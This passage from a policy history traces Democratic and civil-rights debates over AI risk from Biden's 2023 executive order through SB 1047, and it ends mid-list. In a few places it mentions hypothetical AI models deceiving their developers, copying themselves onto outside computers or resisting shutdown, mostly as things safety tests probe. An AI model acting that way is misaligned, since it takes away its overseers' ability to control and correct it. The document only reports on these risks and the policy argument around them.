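The rest of the order dealt largely with present harms. The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers on surveillance, job quality and displacement, and remind them that they must pay workers for all their hours even when software monitors them. The Justice Department had to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices within 90 days and report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. Housing officials had to explain how tenant-screening software could violate fair-housing law. The health department had to plan how states should use algorithms in public benefits, including how people could appeal to a human, and set up a program to track clinical errors that AI causes in hospitals.

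Biden had much less power here over private companies than over the government's own software. He could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to check lending models for bias. But his order required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Biden suggested drawing these from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They included testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and giving them a human remedy. Systems used for national security were exempt.

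Mark MacCarthy complained that Biden's order relied on voluntary measures for almost everything except safety tests. That was true for private companies, so a bank could ignore most of the civil-rights section. But the order bound federal agencies, and a benefits office had to change how it worked.

The order's definition of red-teaming is one place where Biden combined the two agendas. Under it, testers look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behavior and potential misuse, so the same team could in principle check a model for racial bias and for help with a pathogen. Mostly, though, the order puts the two agendas in separate sections and assigns them to separate agencies. This made it easier for Democrats to accept, because neither side had to give anything up, but it didn't settle what would happen when the two competed for the same staff.

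### What moved Biden, according to his aides

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published on the day of the signing, draws on interviews with Biden's aides to describe his interest in AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into a fake conversation. Reed had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with him at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

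The film does little to explain Biden's interest in AI. Biden had told Air Force cadets about worried AI scientists on 1 June, six weeks before the film opened, and Reed did not say that it prompted his interest. Reed also had reason to portray Biden as engaged on the day of a major announcement.

Voice cloning explains more, but only for part of the order. Boak and O'Brien report that fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling AI content, and that he wanted to stop scammers from imitating older people's relatives. Those worries explain the watermarks but not the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which looks like the work of specialists. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that at the signing Biden called AI the greatest change he could think of in his lifetime and joked about the fake pictures. None of these remarks shows whether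 he thought AI could kill everyone.

Boak and O'Brien also describe two other influences. Biden believed the government had been late to deal with social media and did not want to repeat the mistake, and labor and civil-rights groups put significant pressure on the White House to deal with real-world harms. Several of these groups had asked Biden in writing to make the Blueprint's five principles the centerpiece of the order before it appeared, according to the Center for American Progress' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public*.

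They got part of what they wanted. Just before Biden signed the order, ReNika Moore, the American Civil Liberties Union's racial justice director, said the group had met White House officials to make sure "we're holding the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was pleased that the White House had included labor, civil rights, privacy and competition in the order. In her view, it showed that nobody could handle AI's future risks "without adequately dealing with the present." She also wanted strong enforcement, because companies were trying to set the rules for themselves.

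Myers West's claim is too strong if she meant it literally. The Commerce Department could have collected test results on bioweapons whether or not anyone fixed tenant screening. The claim is more convincing as a point about habits, since a government that never enforces its rules on today's software is unlikely to enforce them on a superintelligence.

Other allied groups had narrower complaints. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the order a meaningful step forward but said it did too little about harmful police uses of AI, such as discriminatory facial recognition. On policing, Biden had mostly asked for a report. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, was unsure whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023)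 urged Congress to pass a comprehensive civil-rights law.

### Harris in London

Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about AI at the U.S. embassy in London. She was in Britain for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit, which began that day and focused on the most capable models.

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons. She said people called these threats existential "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity." She called them profound "without question" and said they demanded global action. Then she turned to threats already doing harm that "to many people, also feel existential," and asked four questions.

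Harris first asked about a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracy when people cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk," from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

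Explaining the purpose of the speech to reporters beforehand, a White House official said that many people wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats," and that Harris often answered them by asking, "existential to whom?" (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). She believed that governments could and must deal with both kinds of harm. She objected to exclusive attention to catastrophe, but did not deny that a catastrophe could happen or call it a distraction. Some coverage did not make this distinction clear. The White House's own press roundup, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, includes the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris."

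The British had wanted the week to focus on their summit, but Harris mentioned it only briefly. In a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023), a source in Britain's technology department said the American announcements were "not necessarily a bad thing," but that Britain would prefer guests not to leave early.

### Where the meaning shifts

In the debate about extinction, an existential threat is a threat to humanity's survival. Harris moved away from this meaning before she mentioned the senior. Her examples were weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions," which would be horrifying but would leave billions of people alive. Both examples also involve people misusing AI. She said nothing about an AI that nobody can stop, although Biden had just asked companies about that risk in an executive order.

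In her four questions, Harris openly used "existential" to mean a threat to the existence, or the way of life, of whoever suffers it. She said that these harms "feel" existential, and she specified whose existence was in question with words such as "for him". The senior might die without treatment. The word is closer to a metaphor for the woman and the father, whose lives may be ruined without ending. Democracy, as an institution, can literally cease to exist.

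Her questions are effective because it would be callous to answer no. But someone who answers yes has agreed only that the harm is terrible for that person and that somebody should prevent it. They haven't agreed on how the harm compares with extinction, or that the same policy would help with both.

One difference is the number of people harmed. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10 million, the figure Andrew Ng later gave the Senate for one scenario, the expected toll among 8 billion people is 800 deaths. A government might reasonably spend its time on faulty insurance algorithms instead. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, had a much higher figure in mind when he told Time magazine that even a tiny risk of human extinction was too great to ignore, because "one in a 1000 happens," as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs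 AI Tactics* (2024). At those odds the expected toll is 8 million. Harris gave no probability, though how much attention extinction deserves depends heavily on it.

The cases also differ in whether the harm can be corrected. A court can free the jailed father, and engineers and lawmakers can keep the next man out of jail, though nobody can give the father back the lost years. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is the main reason people who fear extinction want proof of safety in advance, whereas much civil-rights law works through complaints, appeals and lawsuits after the harm. The loss of democracy is somewhere in between, because countries have recovered from dictatorship, but a government that falls to disinformation may also lose the courts and elections needed to put things right.

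Still, there was a good case for a single definition. Some safeguards serve both purposes, including tests before release, accident reporting and outside scrutiny of companies' claims about their products. Companies would also find it harder to present themselves as responsible by worrying about the distant future while their current products hurt people. The wider definition also gave unions and civil-rights groups a reason to support institutions that might otherwise have been left to the people who feared extinction. Soon after the speech, the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, wrote to Harris to praise the administration for making AI safety a priority. Its letter cited fake audio and video of politicians in Slovakia and Britain.

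The phrase "full spectrum" doesn't help officials set priorities. Harris said, "We must manage all these dangers," which is easy to agree with in principle, but an agency with ten engineers would have to choose what they test.

### The AI Safety Institute

The United States AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in the speech, had the same problem from the start. Biden's order had not mentioned the institute, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies.

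According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" and red-team AI systems. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The announcement did not rank these tasks or give the institute any power to block the release of an AI model.

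Harris's other announcements that day mostly concerned present harms. The budget office published draft rules for the government's use of AI. Ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and international rules. Catastrophe was not one of the five subjects, though the work on international rules could include it.

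### What the government carried out

Agencies did much of what Biden had asked. By the order's first anniversary they had taken more than 100 actions, according to a White House count that Bagchi repeats in *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*. The count includes reports and meetings, so it is a better measure of how much agencies did than of how well they protected people. Bagchi, writing for the Leadership Conference, welcomed agencies' work on bias but promised to keep checking whether it was robust enough.

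Biden also issued the national security memorandum on AI that his order had called for. It appeared on 24 October 2024 and ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for the reporting duty in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

### The 2024 campaign

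Harris became the Democratic candidate that summer with more experience of AI policy than any previous nominee, and she made little use of it. Chakravorti, in *If Kamala Harris was the czar of anything it would be AI*, found it strange that her campaign biography did not mention the subject. At the convention in August she promised that the United States would lead the world on AI and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century," as Mintz (2024), a law firm, reported. Speakers there made little reference to technology policy at all, according to GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?*

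The party platform devoted seven paragraphs to AI, which it described as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril," a phrase from the first sentence of Biden's order. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk was a promise to invest in the AI Safety Institute so it could evaluate "dangerous capabilities." The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding safety laws, praised the platform's language but complained that nearly everything in those paragraphs was voluntary. The exception was a ban on voice impersonation, the technology that Reed said had alarmed Biden.

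The platform is weak evidence of what Harris thought. Its drafters had written it for Biden, and delegates approved it with references to his "second term" still in place, as WHYY's *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden's 'second term'* (2024) reported. But Harris added little of her own. She had told an audience in London that AI could endanger humanity's existence, but she evidently did not expect that repeating the warning in Pennsylvania would win votes.

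### The revocation

Republicans had promised to end the order. In the platform they adopted in July 2024, they called it dangerous and said it "hinders AI Innovation and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. The charge about "Leftwing ideas" referred to the order's equity provisions. When Biden signed the order, the conservative activist Christopher Rufo had accused Democrats of wanting to put critical race theory into every aspect of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*.

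Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In another order that December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry." Biden's order hardly fits that description, since it required reports and left companies free to build what they liked. The AI Safety Institute survived because Biden's order had not created it, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety."

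Because the order joined the two agendas, both fell when it was cancelled. An order about bioweapons and loss of control alone might not have lasted either, since the Republicans' first complaint was about innovation, and a reporting duty for the largest companies would have attracted that complaint by itself. The more serious weakness was that a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Harris had said in London that Congress should turn the protections into law, but it had not.

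Part of the security agenda returned in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order aims to expand voluntary national-security oversight of the most advanced models without requiring licenses. Some of its tasks resemble those that Trump had revoked.

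## The civil-rights case for putting present harms first

Kamala Harris told her London audience in November 2023 that governments must manage every danger from AI, but she did not rank the dangers. Many civil-rights and labor groups wanted present harms ranked first. A month later Janet Haven, the executive director of the research institute Data & Society, argued for this in a paper for Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios.

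### Haven's argument

"A possible doomsday situation is, to be sure, a risk," wrote Haven (2023) in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, so she was not rejecting extinction warnings as false. She wanted Congress to put present harms ahead of them, for four reasons:

1. Nobody can prove or disprove a claim about a hypothetical future AI.
2. No empirical evidence justifies putting such a claim first. Governments that tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons already knew what the bombs did to people and societies, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI.
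3. Doomsday scenarios could distract Congress from passing laws against harms that Americans are suffering now. This assumes that Congress has only so much attention to give to AI.
4. Laws against present harms would also prepare the country for future ones, because they would create the means to test AI systems, see how they work and refuse to use them.

The last reason matters most to a senator who takes extinction seriously. If Haven is right about it, Congress could address biased software first and still be preparing for a dangerous superintelligence.

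She used "refusal" to mean deciding not to use an AI system, or to stop using one, after tests show that it is unsafe, is ineffective or violates people's rights. For example, a housing agency could drop software that turns away qualified tenants. Haven called the same option "an irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about AI's existential threat.

She also wrote that most Americans were concerned about AI in hiring, health care and their private lives, and that their representatives should respond. She doubted that alignment research, which Schumer praised at the end of the forum, could protect the public by itself, because an AI system can do exactly what a developer with bad intentions wants. People who fear extinction sometimes neglect this problem, though a government with full control of a superintelligence could still use it against its own citizens.

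### Bender and Hanna's stronger claim

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, go further than Haven. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American's February 2024 issue, they call the idea of a rogue AI destroying humanity a "fantasy" and accuse companies of using it to misdirect regulators.

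Bender and Hanna argue that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. They say people read meaning into the output, much as they do with a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. They dismiss much of the research that suggests otherwise as "junk science." Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. OpenAI reported that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but would not let outsiders check that data.

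Haven, Bender and Hanna want Congress to act on many of the same harms, so an opponent could easily quote all three as if they held one view, but new evidence could affect their arguments differently. If a model deceived its developers and copied itself onto outside computers, Haven could give that danger higher priority without giving up her argument, while Bender and Hanna would have to abandon much of theirs.

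Their complaint about secrecy was fair. Their claim that models cannot reason was already in dispute in 2024 and has since become much harder to defend. It also proves less than they suggest, because a program can spread across a network without understanding anything, as computer viruses do.

Haven's colleague Jenna Burrell made a related charge about motive in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023). She pointed out that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that new European rules might force OpenAI out of Europe. Those rules covered issues such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warning was false, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work at universities, gave the same warning.

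There is also little sign that the warnings brought in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. They thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the boom and the alarm. Most of them are academic philosophers, though Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

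### Fellows in Senate offices

In October 2023, while the Senate forums were under way, a Politico article gave critics of the extinction warnings a more concrete grievance. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI catastrophe, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022.

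Two Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, had Horizon fellows. Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. Heinrich hosted the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who also had one fellow each. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that extinction warnings would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction."

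Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

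Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity." Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices each said that their senator made his own decisions.

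A Fortune newsletter by Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, overstates slightly when it calls the influence covert, since Politico had found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. Politico established access, but it did not show that a fellow had changed a bill, and Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Altman had publicly urged Congress to license advanced AI, so Blumenthal didn't need a fellow to suggest it. Blumenthal's framework also gave people a right to human review and let them sue over civil-rights violations, which suggests his office had not lost interest in present harms.

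Raji worried more specifically that licensing would protect the leading companies, since few others could meet the terms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that rules for frontier models burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone. That is true of start-ups with small models, which would escape the rules. But Raji's worry holds for a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI, because it would have to pay for a license before it had OpenAI's revenue.

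Politico reported that the civil-rights side was lobbying too. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and several allied groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about how existing AI harmed civil rights. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, attended. Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than Open Philanthropy's network.

### The letter to Raimondo

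The groups next turned to Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, whose department included NIST and its new AI Safety Institute. Twenty-one organizations signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), dated 18 March. They included Data & Society, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Mozilla, Fight for the Future and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Labor signers included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Communications Workers of America and the National Employment Law Project.

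They conceded that novel risks deserved "some attention" but did not want it to come at the expense of work on existing harms. In particular, they asked Raimondo and NIST to:

- staff and fund all the work that Biden's executive order had given NIST, including its help with safeguards for the government's own use of AI;
- make the AI Safety Institute responsible for ordinary automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models;
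- develop evidence-based methods of finding, measuring and reducing harm;
- study how people and institutions use an AI system, along with its technical flaws.

Much of the letter's reasoning, and some of its wording, comes from Haven's statement. The signers called methods such as testing before deployment "evergreen," meaning that NIST could use them against both today's discrimination and a future AI that hijacked critical infrastructure. They sent copies to the director of the AI Safety Institute and to Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff.

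NIST was facing budget cuts, and the signers acknowledged that it might have to make hard choices. The two agendas were therefore competing for the same staff and money, which was less clearly true in the Senate. An engineer assigned to bioweapons tests could not spend those hours on software that denies medical benefits.

Two months later, in Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails*, five groups, including the AFL-CIO's institute, Public Citizen and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, asked the senators to include protections for workers, civil rights and elections in their expected package of AI bills. Public Citizen's Lisa Gilbert called AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy" in the group's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*. Like Harris, she applied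 "existential", a word from the extinction debate, to other harms.

### Can anyone test a doomsday claim?

Haven took the point about unfalsifiable claims from Burrell, who wrote that nobody can disprove something that has not quite happened yet. That is true of any forecast until its date arrives. But Burrell's essay also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which a shortage of radiologists had contradicted. So forecasts about AI can fail, and people can hold the forecasters to account. Extinction forecasts are harder to judge because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

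The steps that lead to a catastrophe are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, lies to its developers, copies itself or resists shutdown. Biden's order had asked companies for results on some of these. Haven praised researchers for testing whether AI could design new poisons and bioweapons, because this helped them understand how a model might become an existential threat. Her example weakens her claim that nobody can test such threats. Her objection is stronger against people who say the danger is certain and would not change their minds no matter how many tests were reassuring.

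By comparing AI with nuclear weapons, she asks for evidence that nobody could have in time. Hiroshima showed what one bomb did, and most of the world survived to respond. Lawmakers judging the risk of extinction have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests and smaller accidents.

That evidence was thin in 2023, as Bengio told the same forum, but there was more by September 2026. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of the progressive magazine The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively after a run of reports about AI's destructive power. The reports do not show that extinction is likely, but Haven's description of runaway AI as confined to "thought experiments" is out of date.

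Still, her language was broader than her conclusion, which objected only to lawmakers who gave doomsday scenarios their main or "undivided" attention. Schumer had given those scenarios one forum out of nine.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Haven never explained why Congress could not deal with both dangers. Venkatasubramanian did, when he told Politico of a sense in Washington that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention." He may well be right about Congress, but that would not show that extinction warnings use up the one chance. The best experiments on distraction studied the public rather than Congress.

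For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines, and every other participant saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times so that the style stayed constant.

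Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat one below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
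|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
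| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points in the second study. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

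Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but the article gives no results by party, so it cannot show whether Democrats reacted differently from Republicans.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which reports mixed effects and no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further still and treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true." Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

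### Why a survey cannot settle what Congress does

A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. A few leaders and their aides decide what a legislature takes up, and they respond to donors, lobbyists and the chance of a deal with the other party as well as to public concern. An extinction warning could change their agenda without changing voters' minds. Voters can also stay worried about biased software for years while Congress does nothing about it. Showing participants five headlines in one sitting also does little to reproduce the effects of several years of lobbying.

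A direct test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms would count the hearings, bills, staff and money devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023, then estimate what would have happened without the warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals, but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

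Swoboda and Uuk's group pointed out that Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Gavin Newsom had signed California bills on deepfakes. These measures show that officials could still act on present harms after 2023, but not how much more they might have done without the extinction warnings. The group accepts that there may be "some" distraction and some real trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may not help keep a model under control.

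The record in Congress offers little support for the strong version of the charge. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, people worried about extinction had not won a licensing requirement for frontier developers, and civil-rights groups had not won a comprehensive law on algorithmic bias, so Democrats had not traded one law for the other. The better evidence that the two causes competed comes from NIST, which had fixed tasks and a shrinking budget.

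### Where the same rules help, and where they don't

A common reply to the distraction argument is that both groups need much the same rules. Testing before release is the best example. Suppose Congress required a company to test a new general-purpose model, show the results to a regulator and fix serious faults before selling it. One team could give the model identical job applications under different names to check for racial bias. Another could ask it for help with a pathogen, or see whether it tried to copy itself. Both tests would depend on the same legal duty and power to delay a release.

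The match is imperfect even here, because a check before release comes in time for biased software but may come too late for a model that escapes control in the lab. Haven's power of refusal has the same limit, since it lets a hospital or housing agency stop using an AI system but would not let anyone stop a company from training one.

Size thresholds divide the two agendas more sharply. The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a landlord's tenant-screening formula or a hospital's sepsis model would use. A rule with that threshold would miss nearly all the harms on Haven's list. A law requiring bias audits of lending and hiring software would cover small programs, but it would miss the most capable model in the world if no bank or employer used it. Lawmakers can pass both, but if they can pass only one, the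 choice matters a great deal to both groups.

The agendas can also conflict over open-source models. A week after the letter to Raimondo, civil-society groups and academics sent her another, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Outsiders can inspect an open model for bias without the developer's permission. But nobody can recall an open model once it has been released, which is why Bengio had warned the Senate against releasing the most capable ones.

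### Where the groups stood in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the groups' most urgent fight in Washington was over preemption, a federal ban on state AI laws. In June the AFL-CIO and 29 national labor organizations asked senators to remove such a ban from Trump's budget bill (*Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, from TTD, the AFL-CIO's transportation arm). The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. When Trump tried to block state laws by executive order in December, the Leadership Conference (2025) called it "another free pass for tech companies." The National Urban League and the NAACP joined the protest in the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading civil rights organizations respond to executive order*. Because a ban on state laws threatened rules about both catastrophe and bias, nobody had to rank the two to oppose it.

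The NAACP took up a more local issue. It held a summit on "dirty AI data centers" and planned to campaign on them before the 2026 midterm elections. In February 2026 the Leadership Conference criticized the Defense Department for pressing Anthropic to lift restrictions on the use of its AI. The group objected to mass domestic surveillance in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Department of Defense's Power Grab* (2026) and did not mention loss of control.

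The clearest change came in March 2026, when two signers of the letter to Raimondo, Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO's technology institute, supported the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles include a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The declaration also calls for off-switches and a ban on AI designed to replicate itself or resist shutdown. These measures respond directly to the extinction warning, and the 2024 demands included nothing like them.

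The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation also gave their support, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Three months earlier, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) had named Whittaker as a leading critic of the superintelligence narrative, which she said diverted attention from concentrated economic power.

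Supporters agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, which also cover monopolies, privacy, child safety and companies' liability, so a union could join mainly because of those issues. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that in May the Future of Life Institute, in turn, signed a letter asking Congress to center AI legislation on workers.

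When union leaders spoke for themselves, they still talked mostly about jobs. In April, Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called the AI race "reckless and dangerous," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The phrase could have come from an extinction warning, but she was appearing with Bernie Sanders at an event about AI replacing workers. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that the heads of the United Auto Workers and the two main teachers' unions joined them. In June, Shuler complained to Axios of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials on putting workers at the center.

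The groups stated their priorities most clearly on 16 July 2026, when thirty organizations sent the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). The signers included Public Citizen, Data & Society, the AFL-CIO and its technology institute. They wanted independent bias audits, privacy rules, job training, a right to sue and no preemption. They also wanted Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law, so that victims could win a discrimination case by showing that an AI system harmed a protected group, without having to prove intent.

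The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence, although one of its addressees, Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO institute had supported a ban on superintelligence four months earlier but left it out when they told House Democrats what any comprehensive AI law should contain. They seem to have added the ban to their program without yet making it a priority.

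Fight for the Future, which signed both the Raimondo letter and the July letter, changed its language more openly after AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that unregulated AI posed "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself." Greer's demands were mostly familiar. She wanted strict regulation of existing and future harms that didn't damage open-source models or favor the largest companies, and she wanted lawmakers to listen to affected communities before executives.

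Others on the left did not change their position. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their work. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. She also reported that AI stocks had fallen during the latest alarm, which weakens the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. Bender and Hanna also held to their position, and in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), written with Muldowney, they regretted that "policymakers who should know better" were falling for what they considered Big Tech's story.

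## California: Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signature of SB 53, 2024 to 2025

Democrats in Washington could blame a divided Congress for the lack of an AI law, but in California they held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers of the legislature. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk. Its fate depended almost entirely on his own party. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener.

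### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order and added a cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market rates. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

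The developer's duties concerned "critical harm," which the bill defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
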